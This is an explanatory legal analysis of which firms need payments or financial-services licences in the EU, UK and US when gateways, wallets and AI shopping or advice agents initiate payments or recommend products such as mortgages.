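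The new EU rules help only a little in drawing the line at payment initiation. The Fine Print's *It's... PSD3 Time! Well, Almost* (2026) points out that PSD3 defines the *execution* of a payment as beginning once its initiation is complete. This separates the initiation firm from the bank but not from the software company behind it, and most of the arguments are about that second boundary.

In a November 2017 guidance notice, BaFin tried to distinguish technical service providers from payment initiation services. PayTechLaw's *Technical Service Provider or Payment Initiation Service?* calls the distinction one of the trickiest questions in PSD2 and says the notice goes into some detail but leaves questions open.

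### Gateways

A payment gateway is the software behind an online checkout. It collects the buyer's card details, encrypts them, passes them to the shop's payment firm and returns "approved" or "declined". It is the online equivalent of a card terminal, and most people in the industry have treated it as one.

A gateway is better understood as working for the shop or the shop's payment firm than as an initiation service. It delivers a card payment to a licensed firm that has agreed to process it, and does not go into the buyer's bank account to place an order there. On a literal reading, it could still look like an initiation service, since it sends a message that ends with money leaving the buyer's account, and PSD2 does not mention gateways by name. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of the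 Payment Services Regulation, settles the point by adding gateways to the examples of technical services.

A gateway can still need a licence for other reasons. One that receives the money and pays it out to the shop fails the possession test. Acquiring is a separate payment service, in which a firm contracts with a shop to accept and process payments that result in a transfer of money to the shop. Under PSD2's recitals, merely processing data or operating terminals for payment firms is not acquiring, but a gateway that promises the shop a complete payment service may find it hard to describe its work that way. The FCA's UK guidance lists the exclusion for technical service providers with the same limit as EU law, so it does not cover payment initiation or account information services.

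### Apple Pay and other wallets

Apple Pay is a pass-through wallet, which means Apple never holds the money being paid. When a customer adds a bank card to her phone and the bank approves it, the phone stores a token, a number that stands in for the real card number. At the till she unlocks the payment with her face or fingerprint, and the phone transmits the token with a one-time code. The payment then takes the usual route through the shop's payment firm and the card network to her bank, which decides whether to approve it.

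Under PSD2 this generally made Apple a technical service provider, although the directive does not mention wallets. The Council of the European Union text now does, and it treats a pass-through wallet as a technical service if no money is stored in it, its provider never possesses the money, and the provider works under contract with the customer's payment firms in a closed system. The rule covers both wallets that use a tokenised card and wallets that make a transfer from a bank account.

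The contract condition matters because a wallet that sends transfers from a bank account does much the same thing as Sofort, which had no contract with the banks. A bank that has a contract with the wallet provider has had the chance to examine the provider and set terms, and can cut it off. Lawmakers have in effect accepted the bank's control as a substitute for a supervisor's. Without the contract, the provider could not rely on this rule and might well be running a payment initiation service. Whether the same software needs a licence could therefore depend on whether the bank had agreed to it.

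That solution depends on the bank having enough bargaining power to control its supplier, which may be true when the supplier is a small wallet company but is doubtful when it is Apple.

With a staged wallet, unlike the other kind, the provider first takes money from the customer's card or account and then pays the shop, though a customer at the till might not notice the difference. The agreed text treats a staged wallet as a payment instrument, and issuing one as a payment service, even if both steps happen at the same moment.

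Until now, the main European guidance on pass-through wallets has concerned authentication. EU law requires strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity such as a phone and a fingerprint, for most electronic payments. The EBA said in answers published in January 2023 that a bank must require this authentication when a customer adds a card to a wallet. The bank may outsource the checks to the wallet provider but remains responsible for them. Under these answers, the provider stayed outside the regulatory perimeter and was regulated through the bank.

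### Software that passes on instructions

Suppose a small firm uses an accounting program to pay its suppliers. The owner selects the invoices to pay, and the program sends the details to a licensed payment initiation firm, which asks her to approve the payments with her bank. The licensed firm has a contract with her, identifies itself to the bank and places the orders. The software company supplies a form and a connection, so it has a good claim to be a technical service provider. The agreed Regulation supports that claim, because its list of technical services now includes "consumer-facing interfaces used to collect payment information".

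If the program instead stored the owner's banking credentials and placed the orders itself, the software company would be doing what Sofort did, even if it had a licensed partner for another part of its business. Taylor Wessing similarly says that companies building the infrastructure for AI payment agents may qualify for the exclusion if a licensed firm initiates or executes the payment.

Many arrangements fall between these two. The software might choose the date of each payment, hold a long-lasting permission issued by the licensed firm, or decide which invoices to pay without asking. In each case a licensed firm still sends the payment order, but the software company has taken over more of the decision. The definition of payment initiation refers to the order and doesn't mention who decided to make it, so a supervisor who checks only who sent the order will always find a licensed firm.

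Account information raises a similar problem, because often one firm fetches the data and another shows it to the customer. Under British guidance, the firm that provides the consolidated information to the customer at her request is providing the regulated service. A firm that only fetches data for that firm can therefore remain a technical supplier.

The new EU rules instead start with the firm that collects data from payment accounts. Under the Council of the European Union text, that firm must always be regulated, even if it passes the data to someone else. The recitals give the example of a lender or accounting service that receives the data with the customer's consent and uses it to provide its own non-payment service. According to The Fine Print, the definition goes further, and both firms in a chain would need authorisation if the second also gives the customer account information.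 It notes that intermediate firms have had several ways to avoid authorisation under PSD2.

### What the Regulation asks of technical providers

Strong customer authentication also exposed a practical problem with leaving technical firms outside the regulatory perimeter. PSD2 made banks and other payment firms responsible for it, but online card payments could not comply until gateways and shops had changed their systems too. Supervisors could press the licensed firms but had no direct authority over the gateways. Many gateways and shops were not ready when the rules took effect in September 2019, and the EBA let national supervisors give the industry until the end of 2020.

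The Regulation addresses this by imposing duties on some technical providers. The Commission's original draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)367*, kept technical services in the list of exclusions but made them subject to three provisions. The agreed text removes them from that list, leaves them outside the definition of a payment service, and applies seven provisions to their providers. These providers still need no licence, but the Regulation now lists them among the firms it applies to.

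One of the duties is to support strong customer authentication, within the limits of the provider's role. If a gateway fails to do so and fraud results, it is liable to the shop or to the payment firms on either side for their direct financial losses. Its liability must be proportionate to its failure and cannot exceed the amount of the payment. The cap applies to each payment, so a fault that affected 50,000 fraudulent €100 purchases could still cost the gateway up to €5 million. The recital that describes this liability does not list consumers among those who can claim, presumably because they seek refunds from their own bank.

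The payer's bank must also have an outsourcing contract with any firm that itself provides and verifies the proofs of identity. For pass-through wallets, according to the recitals, the bank keeps full liability for any failure to authenticate the customer and has a right to audit the wallet provider's security. Limits on termination fees also apply to technical services bundled with a payment service, so a shop that leaves its payment firm should not face a large bill for returning the terminal.

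Technical providers that serve payment firms also benefit, because phone manufacturers must give them access, on fair terms, to the hardware and software that mobile payments need, such as the chip used for contactless payment.

Freshfields reports that negotiators also discussed specific liability rules for significant market players that provide technical services, but left most of them out. They kept only a right for payment firms to recover money from hosting services that store illegal content leading to fraud.

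### Whether this is supervision

The law firm SZA (2026) calls the position of technical providers "indirect regulation", which is roughly accurate for the outsourcing contracts. The table compares a licensed payment initiation firm with a technical provider that authenticates a bank's customers.

| | Licensed initiation firm | Technical provider |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts business | Authorisation from a supervisor | A contract with the bank |
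| Financial backing | Starting capital and insurance | None under the payment rules |
| Routine checks | By the supervisor | By the bank, if it uses its contractual rights |
| Duties to customers | Set by law | Mostly left to the bank |

The duty to support authentication is less indirect, because it applies to the technical provider itself. The Council of the European Union text also calls for authorities to have powers against third parties, and not only payment firms, that fail in their duties under the Regulation. The Fine Print says that the responsible regulator will be the one in the country where the provider supplies its service. A gateway could therefore answer to a payments regulator for the first time. But this would fall short of supervision, because the regulator would enforce only a few specific duties and would have no say in whether the gateway was fit to open for business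 or who ran it.

PSD3 changes the definition of a payment firm's *agent*, a representative that the firm must register and answer for, and this may also bring a few technical providers closer to the perimeter. An agent will be someone who acts in the firm's name and on its behalf, and who either possesses funds for it or is "directly involved" in providing its payment services. The Fine Print identifies a risk of regulatory creep, since a technical provider might be directly involved in a payment without holding any money. The requirement to act in the payment firm's name should protect most suppliers, because they sell software under their own brand or are not visible to customers. It gives less protection to a company that presents a licensed partner's payment service to customers as the partner's representative.

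The new duties are also narrow. A supplier that plays no part in authentication, such as the maker of the accounting program above, would have almost none of them, however much its software influenced which payments people made. The Commission is to review most of the Regulation after seven years, but it is to review the scope earlier and consider bringing in some of the technical services that are now excluded.

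## Which firm needs a payments licence when an AI agent pays

Neither PSD2 nor the UK's 2017 regulations mention AI agents, so supervisors have to apply tests that lawmakers wrote with marketplaces and online checkouts in mind. According to *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the questions in the EU are who actually provides the payment service, who holds or controls the customer's money, and what counts as valid authorisation once the customer has delegated the purchase. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, adds that a UK regulator that decides an AI system is carrying out a regulated service must still decide whether the platform, the operator or some other institution needs the licence.

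Which firm needs a payments licence depends on how the agent pays. The customer who asked the travel company's agent for next Friday's cheapest train to Cardiff could pay for the £40 ticket in at least five ways.

### Card details passed to the ticket seller

The agent platform can store the customer's card details and enter them on the ticket seller's checkout page, as she would herself. The seller's payment firm then requests the £40 from her bank through the card network. No firm in the agent stack handles the money, and the platform does not instruct her bank, because the request comes from the seller's payment firm.

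Addleshaw Goddard thinks that a system that only stores card details or passes them to merchants may need no authorisation in the UK. Taylor Wessing takes a broader view of EU law, that an agent completing a purchase initiates a payment for the customer and so falls within the scope of payment law. Taken literally, this would almost cover a web browser that fills in a saved card number, although the customer still clicks the button in that case. PSD2 defines a payment initiation service more narrowly than the everyday sense of "initiating" a payment, and a platform that only completes the seller's form probably falls outside that definition.

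The new EU Regulation may further help such a platform when the card is a credit card. A payment initiation service must draw on a payment account, and the Council of the European Union text calls for deciding case by case whether a credit card account qualifies.

Consent is the weak point of this arrangement. Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents* points out that under PSD2 a customer must consent in the form she agreed with her payment firm, here her card issuer. Telling the travel company that its agent may use her card may not be enough. Her contract with the issuer probably also restricts her from sharing her card details. And if the issuer asks her to approve the payment on her phone, the agent has to wait until she does.

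If the travel company instead charges her card itself and then pays the train company, it holds her money for a while. Like the carpenter's marketplace, it then has to show that it is reselling the ticket or qualifies for an exclusion.

### A card token with spending limits

Card networks have begun to give agents a token in place of the card number. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes single-purpose tokens that let the customer control spending and usage, and payment platforms that admit only registered agents. The Cardiff customer would add her card to the travel app, prove her identity to her bank, and set a limit of perhaps £60 for train tickets. The agent would present the token at the checkout, and the network or the bank could refuse a payment outside the limits.

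Visa and Mastercard both have schemes for payments by AI agents. Visa launched its Agentic Ready programme with HSBC, Barclays and Revolut, and Mastercard's Agent Pay is live in the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Payment choice, not cards by default* (Coulson, 2026). (Coulson works for TrueLayer, an open-banking company that competes with cards.) In both schemes, the licensed firms are the customer's bank and the seller's payment firm, which already handle card payments. The agent platform joins as a registered user of the network.

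The platform holds a token but no money, so it resembles a pass-through wallet such as Apple Pay. But a platform that has signed up with a card network rather than with each customer's bank may not meet the contract condition the new EU Regulation sets for such wallets. It could still argue that it falls under the general description of technical services, though nobody has tested this argument.

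Under OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, published in 2025, the platform also doesn't handle the money. It sends the seller an order and a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The seller accepts the order and charges the token through its own payment firm, so the licensed firm is on the seller's side. OpenAI has since withdrawn its instant-checkout pilot, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the notes of a meeting held that June.

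Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does not change who needs a payments licence. It does not prescribe a payment method, and the licensed firm is whichever one supplies the card, account or wallet that the agent uses. AP2 can improve the evidence of consent by adding digitally signed records of what the customer asked for and what the agent is about to buy, so that a bank or seller can compare the two.

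### A bank transfer through open banking

Open banking lets regulated firms reach a customer's bank account with her consent. If the agent uses open banking, the £40 goes straight from her account to the ticket seller's, and again nobody in the agent stack holds the money. But this time someone on the buyer's side sends an instruction to her bank, and whoever sends it is providing a payment initiation service.

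An agent platform that itself sends the payment instruction needs authorisation in both the EU and the UK. It would struggle to operate without it, because banks must give account access only to regulated firms. An unlicensed platform would have to log in with the customer's password, as Sofort once did.

Most platforms will probably use a licensed payment initiation firm instead. If the customer sees the seller and the amount and approves the payment in her banking app, the platform is much like the accounting program that passes invoices to a licensed firm, and only the licensed firm needs authorisation. Taylor Wessing adds that an unregulated company can hardly offer the complete service, from choosing the product to moving the money, without such a partner.

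Ashurst leaves open whether the agent's operator or provider would need authorisation to help initiate such transfers. The doubt is greatest when the customer gives a standing instruction and never sees the individual payments.

### A wallet the agent controls

Freshfields also describes pre-funded "AI wallets", which let an agent spend up to a set limit without asking for approval each time. Suppose the customer loads £200 into one and the agent uses the balance to buy the Cardiff ticket. The firm that takes her £200 owes it to her until it is spent. If sellers other than that firm accept the balance as payment, it is probably electronic money, in which case the issuer needs a licence and has to safeguard the £200.

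A licensed issuer, rather than the agent platform, could hold the balance while the platform decides how to spend it. The platform would not need a licence under the possession test, because it never holds the money. But it would be directing payments from an account at another firm, which again raises the question of who starts the payment.

A platform that receives the customer's money might try to rely on the commercial agent exclusion, because it buys tickets only on the customer's behalf and represents no seller. Its argument would be stronger than most marketplaces' on one point, because its software chooses between sellers and fares, which is the kind of discretion that BaFin found missing in platforms that merely forward orders. However, Ashurst observes that neither EU nor UK law was written with AI in this role in mind, and a supervisor might not accept that software exercises discretion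 on the company's behalf. Commission from sellers would also weaken the claim to act for the buyer alone. Even if the exclusion applied, it would cover only the payment to the seller and not the issuing of electronic money. Under the new Regulation, the EBA is to write guidelines on the exclusion, which may include a collection of typical cases, and a buying agent would be a useful one to add.

Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency, complicate the matter further. Software can send them at any hour without a card or a bank account. Under x402, a protocol for such payments, a website replies to an agent's request with a price, the agent's software signs a payment, and the website releases what the agent wanted. Unlike a card payment, this exchange does not need a bank or a licensed payment firm. Clifford Chance reports that x402 had enabled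 more than 150 million transactions, but that volumes had since fallen materially, raising doubts about whether the early demand was genuine. Stripe launched a rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, in March 2026, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

In the EU, a stablecoin that tracks a single official currency counts as electronic money. In June 2025, the EBA advised supervisors to treat sending such tokens for clients as a payment service. It also advised them to treat a wallet as a payment account if a firm holds the tokens in it and the client can pay others from it. A platform that holds the tokens for its customers therefore probably needs permission under the EU's cryptoasset rules and either a payments licence or a partner that has one.

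UK rules are looser for now. The Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) confirms that stablecoins are not yet regulated for payment transactions. A company that holds a customer's tokens must register with the FCA for anti-money-laundering checks, and it will probably need authorisation to safeguard them once the new cryptoasset activities become regulated in October 2027. The government later wants to bring payments in UK-issued stablecoins under payment law, but leave most foreign stablecoins under the cryptoasset rules unless it has recognised the other country's regime. Most stablecoins in use are dollar tokens, according to Clifford Chance, so firms handling the same ticket purchase for two agents could need different permissions if one agent paid with a British token and the other with an American one.

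Control of a stablecoin wallet depends on digital keys. If the platform has the only key, it can spend everything and looks like a custodian. If the customer keeps the main key and gives the platform a second one that works only for train tickets up to £60, the platform can still spend some of her money without asking her. Neither the EU nor the UK has clearly settled whether that limited power counts as safeguarding or controlling her tokens.

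### An agent inside the bank's own app

The customer might instead ask an agent in her banking app to find and buy the ticket. The bank then replaces the travel company as the operator. It holds her money, starts the payment and carries it out. She also gives her consent directly to the bank, which removes the problem of a bank that never agreed to accept the agent's instructions.

Payment initiation covers only accounts held at another firm, so a bank that pays from its own customer's account is operating that account. The bank's agent could also pay from a customer's account at another firm, since a British bank needs no separate permission for payment services. The model developer and the agent platform are suppliers to the bank and need no payments licence for that role, even if their software selects what to buy. The bank's senior managers are accountable to its supervisor for the whole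 arrangement.

### The American test

The United States has no separate licence for starting payments. The main category is money transmission, which usually covers firms that accept money, or a substitute for money, from one person and transmit it to another. If a traveller in California uses the same app, the platform can pass on her card details, present a token or have a licensed partner debit her bank account. It will usually remain outside the category because it has received no money or substitute for it. Banks are exempt, so the bank would not need a money transmission licence in the banking-app version.

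A money transmitter must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and obtain a licence in nearly every state where it has customers. Operating without a required state licence is also a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the firm did not know it needed one.

If the platform collects $50 from the traveller and forwards it to the ticket seller, it needs an exemption. FinCEN exempts payment processors that meet four conditions. The firm must facilitate a purchase or bill payment, use a clearing and settlement system that admits only regulated financial institutions, and act under a formal agreement, and that agreement must be with at least the seller or creditor who receives the money.

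Many states have a separate exemption for an agent of the payee, meaning a company that collects money for a seller. Typically, the company must have a written agreement with the seller, and the seller must tell the public that the company accepts payments on its behalf. The buyer's debt must also end as soon as the company receives the money, so that she keeps her ticket even if the company goes bankrupt before paying the railway. Ending the debt this way is a central part of the exemption in much of the United States, although a clause to the same effect was not enough by itself to take European platforms outside PSD2.

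Both exemptions suit a travel app that has contracts with a few railways, but not an agent that shops across the whole internet, because that agent has no agreement with most sellers and works for the buyer. EU law is more flexible on the second point, since a commercial agent there may act for the payer. FinCEN also exempts payments that are integral to another service, so an American platform could argue that its payments are integral to the booking service it sells. That argument is strongest when the platform provides a service of its own and passes on money only as part of it. It would be much harder to make for a general shopping agent with a balance that customers can spend anywhere.

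State laws differ, which matters for a product offered nationwide. State regulators drafted a model law, the Money Transmission Modernization Act, and about thirty states have adopted all or part of it. The model includes the exemption for an agent of the payee, and California has had its own version of that exemption since 2015. In other states, a firm may have only a regulator's informal interpretation to rely on, or no exemption at all. Montana has long required no licence. The model also exempts a supplier that handles money for a bank, but only if the bank takes on the whole risk of loss and legal responsibility to customers.

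The differences are greater for stablecoins. New York has required a special licence for virtual-currency businesses since 2015, and California's regime took effect in July 2026. The model law's optional chapter on virtual currency defines control as the power "to execute unilaterally or prevent indefinitely" a transaction. An agent platform with a key that works for purchases up to $60 can execute those purchases alone, so it might have control of that part of the wallet. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, the test is instead whether an intermediary has total independent control over the customer's value, and a limited key probably does not give the platform that much control.

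A firm may be liable for unlicensed money transmission even if it does not control the funds. In 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected the argument that the criminal law on this applies only to people who do. The defendant was a developer of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer allegedly used to hide criminal proceeds. That is very different from an AI agent buying a train ticket, but the ruling makes control a less certain test than FinCEN's guidance suggests.

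### The five arrangements compared

The table splits the bank transfer and the wallet into two cases each, because the answers differ between the cases. "Settled" means the law or official guidance gives a fairly clear answer, and "disputed" means informed lawyers could reasonably disagree. The last two columns show which firm probably needs a licence to provide the arrangement.

| How the agent pays | Who holds the money | Who starts the payment | Who receives the customer's consent | EU and UK licence | US licence |
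|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card details | Her bank, then the seller's payment firm | The customer, through the seller's checkout | The travel company; the bank may not have agreed | None for the platform (largely settled) | None for the platform (largely settled) |
| Card token with limits | Her bank, then the seller's payment firm | The customer, through the seller's checkout | Her bank, when she sets up the token | Probably none for the platform (disputed in the EU if it has no contract with her bank) | None for the platform (largely settled) |
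| Bank transfer she approves each time | Her bank | The initiation firm | The initiation firm and her bank | The initiation firm (settled) | None for a platform that receives no money (largely settled) |
| Bank transfer under a standing mandate | Her bank | The initiation firm or the platform (disputed) | The initiation firm and her bank, in advance | The initiation firm (settled); perhaps the platform as well (disputed) | None for a platform that receives no money (largely settled) |
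| Wallet in ordinary money | The wallet's issuer | The platform or the issuer (disputed) | The issuer, in advance | The issuer (settled); perhaps a separate platform (disputed) | The firm that takes the money (settled, unless an exemption applies) |
| Stablecoin wallet | Whoever controls the keys | The platform | The platform | EU: the custodian (largely settled). UK: no payments licence yet (settled). A platform with a limited key: disputed | The custodian (largely settled, with state differences); a platform with a limited key (disputed) |
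| Bank's own app | The bank | The bank | The bank | The bank (settled) | The bank, under its banking licence (settled) |

### Who starts a payment under a standing mandate

Suppose the Cardiff customer tells the agent to buy her the cheapest morning train ticket every Friday and to spend no more than £60 a week. Each week the platform chooses the seller, the fare and when to buy, then sends the details to a licensed payment initiation firm, which places the order with her bank. She approves nothing after the first day. Is the platform now initiating payments as well?

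The case against a second licence begins with the definition of a payment initiation service as one that places a payment order at the user's request. Only the licensed firm sends an order to the user's bank. The new EU text supports this reading because it treats consumer-facing interfaces as technical services. The UK Treasury's consultation also supports it. It proposes giving an initiation firm the right to lodge a mandate with a bank for a series of payments "to be initiated by" that same firm. Under the proposal, the licensed firm initiates the payments regardless of who chose each one.

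This reading also gives supervisors a workable boundary. Accounting software already picks payment dates, and a company's treasury system may decide which account to use. If every program that influenced the amount or timing counted as an initiator, many software companies would need authorisation for payments that another firm already checks.

The opposing argument relies on the words "at the user's request". The commuter made one general request months ago, and the request that leads to this Friday's payment comes from the platform. If the licensed firm sends whatever the platform tells it to, it provides a connection to the bank but exercises very little judgement. The consultancy Buckingham Capital Consulting would look at who has authority to initiate the transaction, how the business obtains the customer's consent, and whether another authorised firm is "actually responsible" for executing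 the regulated service. Naming a partner in the terms and conditions would not settle those questions.

The history of payment initiation favours this second reading. Lawmakers brought Sofort under supervision even though its software only carried out its users' choices. The commuter's platform makes many of those choices itself. A fault in it could send thousands of customers' money to a fraudulent ticket site, even if the licensed firm transmitted every order correctly.

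The present wording somewhat favours the argument that only the licensed firm initiates the payment, at least if that firm does real work. Coulson describes a form of bank transfer, which TrueLayer calls Bank on File, in which the customer's bank stores her limits on each payment, on total spending and on how long the mandate lasts, and rejects any payment outside them. The platform proposes payments but cannot change the limits. Its claim to be a technical supplier is weaker if it sets the limits itself, or holds a credential that the bank or initiation firm will act on without further checks.

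A payments licence would only partly address the risks of delegated shopping. Some participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable distinguished a narrow instruction, such as paying for a train when the customer boards it, from a broad one, such as finding the best price. When an agent has broad discretion, they expected regulators to ask how it makes choices and whether it has conflicts of interest. A payments supervisor could check that the platform protects its credentials, but would not normally ask whether the platform preferred a ticket seller that paid it commission. But leaving the platform unlicensed would concentrate the compliance burden on the financial firms that regulators can reach, as participants also warned.

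### The problem of explicit consent

Under the UK's 2017 regulations, even a licensed firm needs the commuter's explicit consent before it starts a payment. Payment Expert (2026), a trade news site, reports that the industry has not resolved how consent and liability work when an agent starts or routes the payment. PSD2 does allow a customer to consent to a series of payments. Taylor Wessing thinks a payment firm could draft its contract so that a customer consents in advance to any purchase by an agent that meets the criteria in her instructions.

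A tenant who sets up a monthly payment knows the landlord and the rent, but the commuter doesn't know this week's ticket seller or the exact fare. She has arguably still been explicit, since she named the purpose, the day and a maximum price, and many people think less than that before pressing a checkout button. But her bank may be unable to tell whether a payment meets her conditions. In the US, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Coulson adds that British payment data has no marker to show that an agent generated the payment.

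Coulson also points out that a customer today gives a Bank on File mandate to a particular merchant, and that the current framework does not cleanly allow her to give one to an agent platform that will choose among merchants. Changing the law to allow this would affect licensing as well as consent, because a platform that held such a mandate would find it harder to argue that it merely supplies software to the firm that initiates the payment.

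If the agent buys a ticket for the wrong Friday, the payment still passes every limit the bank can check, because the seller is genuine and the fare is under £60. Taylor Wessing would generally treat the payment as unauthorised, since the customer didn't ask for that ticket, and hold liable the payment firm that let her use the agent. Ashurst considers it unclear who bears the loss when an agent misinterprets its instructions. If Taylor Wessing is right, the licensed firm would pay for the platform's mistakes, so it would have a strong reason to inspect the platform or refuse to work with it.

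Strong customer authentication is harder to reconcile with a standing mandate. It usually requires a person to supply proof such as a fingerprint or a code, and the commuter may be asleep when her agent finds a cheap fare. Ashurst suggests that agents could use existing exceptions, including the one for merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), in which a seller charges a customer under an earlier agreement. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, concludes that the new EU Regulation rules out the MIT exception for purchases an agent makes at the customer's request. The exception would still cover a standing mandate given to the merchant itself, so the commuter could let one train company charge her every week, but her agent could then no longer look for a cheaper seller.

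The UK Treasury has committed to revoking the current authentication regulations so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. In its consultation, the Treasury asks whether the law on consent, authentication and liability needs to change for agent payments, and separately whether the definition of payment initiation is still fit for purpose. But the government expects to keep the regulatory perimeter and its key definitions in legislation. The FCA could therefore make it easier for the commuter's agent to pay, but it could not use its own rules to decide whether the platform behind the agent needs a licence.

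## How the UK's activity test applies to AI agents and general-purpose assistants

Outside payments, a firm also needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries on a listed activity by way of business. The activity must relate to a specified product, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that the FCA's board commissioned. The Treasury defines the activities and the products, and the FCA can recommend changes.

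The test applies regardless of technology, so a company whose software recommends a mortgage faces the same test as a broker who recommends one in person. But people usually know when they have gone to a broker for advice, and they may not notice when an AI agent moves from explaining mortgages to applying for one, because it can do both in a single conversation.

### From explaining a mortgage to applying for one

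Suppose a first-time buyer asks the agent in a property-search app about mortgages. The app company is the operator, and other firms supply the rest of the stack.

A loan secured on the flat she will live in is generally a regulated mortgage contract, a product covered by the Regulated Activities Order, the 2001 legislation that lists regulated activities. If she planned to let the flat to tenants, the Order would usually not cover the loan as a regulated mortgage contract. The agent could also recommend an ordinary savings account for her deposit without giving regulated advice, because the advice activities do not cover such accounts.

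She starts by asking how a fixed rate differs from a tracker. The answer is information, which anyone may give. In *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, Davies gives a similar example of an AI that explains an ISA (a tax-free savings or investment account).

Then she asks which kind of rate would suit her, and the agent recommends a fixed rate because her monthly budget is tight. This probably isn't advice in the legal sense, though most people would call it that. Advising on mortgages means advising on the merits of taking out or changing a *particular* mortgage contract, and the agent has so far recommended only a type of rate.

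When the agent tells a user to take a named building society's five-year fixed-rate mortgage, the app company is advising on a particular contract and needs authorisation if it does so as a business. The definition does not require the advice to reflect the user's circumstances, so the company would still be advising if it gave every user the same recommendation.

What counts as regulated investment advice also depends on whether the firm is authorised. Since 2018, most authorised firms have been treated as giving it only when they make a personal recommendation, meaning one presented as suitable for the customer or based on the customer's circumstances. Unauthorised firms cannot rely on this narrower definition, so the same remark can be regulated advice when an unauthorised technology company makes it but not when a bank does.

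Arranging is a separate activity, and it takes two forms. The first is helping to bring about a particular mortgage, which the app company does when its agent fills in a user's application from her payslips and sends it to the lender. The second is wider and covers standing arrangements made with a view to users taking out mortgages, even if no user ever does. A page of current deals with links to the lenders' application forms could meet the second definition before the agent has recommended anything.

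Two exclusions limit the wider form. One covers firms that only provide a means for the parties to communicate, such as a telephone company. The other covers a firm that introduces customers to an authorised broker or lender, as long as it first tells them about any commission or group connection and handles none of their money except its own fees. An app that only introduced customers on those terms could therefore stay outside the perimeter, but one that also chose the mortgage and completed the form could not rely on either exclusion.

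The credit broking rules cover most consumer credit, but for home loans the rules on arranging largely replace them. If the buyer also asks for a £5,000 personal loan to furnish the flat, introducing her to a lender is credit broking, and there is no equivalent exclusion for introductions to authorised firms. Offering the same referral button could therefore require authorisation for the personal loan but not for the much larger mortgage.

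A firm can breach the UK's financial promotion restriction without carrying on any regulated activity. An unauthorised firm must not, in the course of business, communicate an invitation or inducement to take out a mortgage or make an investment unless an authorised firm has approved the content or an exemption applies. A neutral explanation of fixed rates is not an inducement, but the words "Lock in this rate today" next to the name of a lender that paid to appear very probably count as one.

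This prohibition fits badly with software that writes a new message for every customer, because an authorised firm can hardly approve a text before it exists. An exemption for mere conduits protects firms that pass on other people's promotions without selecting or altering them, but a language model writes its own promotions.

### Which firm is giving the advice

In the property app, the operator is most naturally seen as the firm carrying on the regulated activity. The model developer's software produced the words "take the five-year fix", but the operator offered the service to the buyer, who would reasonably think the recommendation came from the operator. Unlike payment law, the Order has no general exclusion for technology suppliers. A supplier's defence is that it is not the firm advising or arranging. This defence would be weaker for an integrator that hosted the agent, dealt with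 the lenders itself and earned commission on each completed mortgage.

The app company could instead bring in an authorised mortgage broker to make the recommendation and submit the application. The broker would then be responsible for both. In the FCA's view, an authorised firm and its senior managers are responsible for compliance whether they built the AI system or bought it.

The buyer might also skip the app and ask a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. One company may then fill all four layers, which makes it clear which firm is involved but leaves open whether that firm is carrying on a regulated activity at all.

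The FCA's published position has been that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, accepts that there are "genuine legal complications" but thinks the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny.

The business test is the strongest point in the FCA's favour. For advising on and arranging mortgages, the legislation makes this test narrower than usual by requiring the firm to carry on the business of engaging in that particular activity. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can argue that it is not in that business, since it charges the same subscription whether or not the customer mentions a mortgage.

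A developer can be in several businesses at once. If its assistant recommends particular mortgages to thousands of people a week, and some of them subscribe partly for that reason, the activity is regular and commercial. If a lender also paid the developer a referral fee, it would be much harder for the developer to argue that mortgage advice is not part of its business.

A developer might also rely on an exclusion written for publishers. It covers advice in newspapers, and in services that supply regularly updated news or information, if the publication or service as a whole does not exist mainly to give financial advice or lead people into transactions. A general-purpose assistant easily meets the condition about purpose, but it is far more doubtful that a private conversation about one buyer's salary and deposit resembles a news service.

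The FCA's position is therefore easier to defend for typical questions than for all questions. An assistant that explains tracker rates is plainly outside the perimeter. One that has stored the buyer's income and names a specific mortgage meets the definition of advice, and only the business test or the publishers' exclusion might keep its developer outside the perimeter.

### The FCA's statement of November 2026

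On 24 November 2026 the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* set out the regulator's expectations for banks, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to offer AI agents in financial services. The statement creates no new licensing requirement.

Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the FCA told technology companies that describing themselves as technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation, and that they should look at what their agents do. BaFin had taken a similar position on marketplaces whose terms said they represented the seller.

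*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA named payment services, financial promotions, credit broking or intermediation, and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. Albu also lists "authorised information services", which probably means the account information services regulated under payment law. The FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond providing information and initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. It said it would, if necessary, use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without authorisation.

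The FCA also warned that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will need it later as they develop. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information, then gains functions that bring it within the perimeter. If the property app adds an "apply now" button, someone at the company has chosen to add it and had the chance to take legal advice first.

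An agent's behaviour can also change without such a decision. If the model developer releases a version that is more likely to give direct answers, the agent may start to name lenders where it used to describe types of mortgage. The app company would then be giving regulated advice because of another firm's update, and might not notice until it read the conversations. The FCA plans to assess agent services continuously, including how they change over time, but the operator has to do so as well, since it would be carrying on the activity without authorisation.

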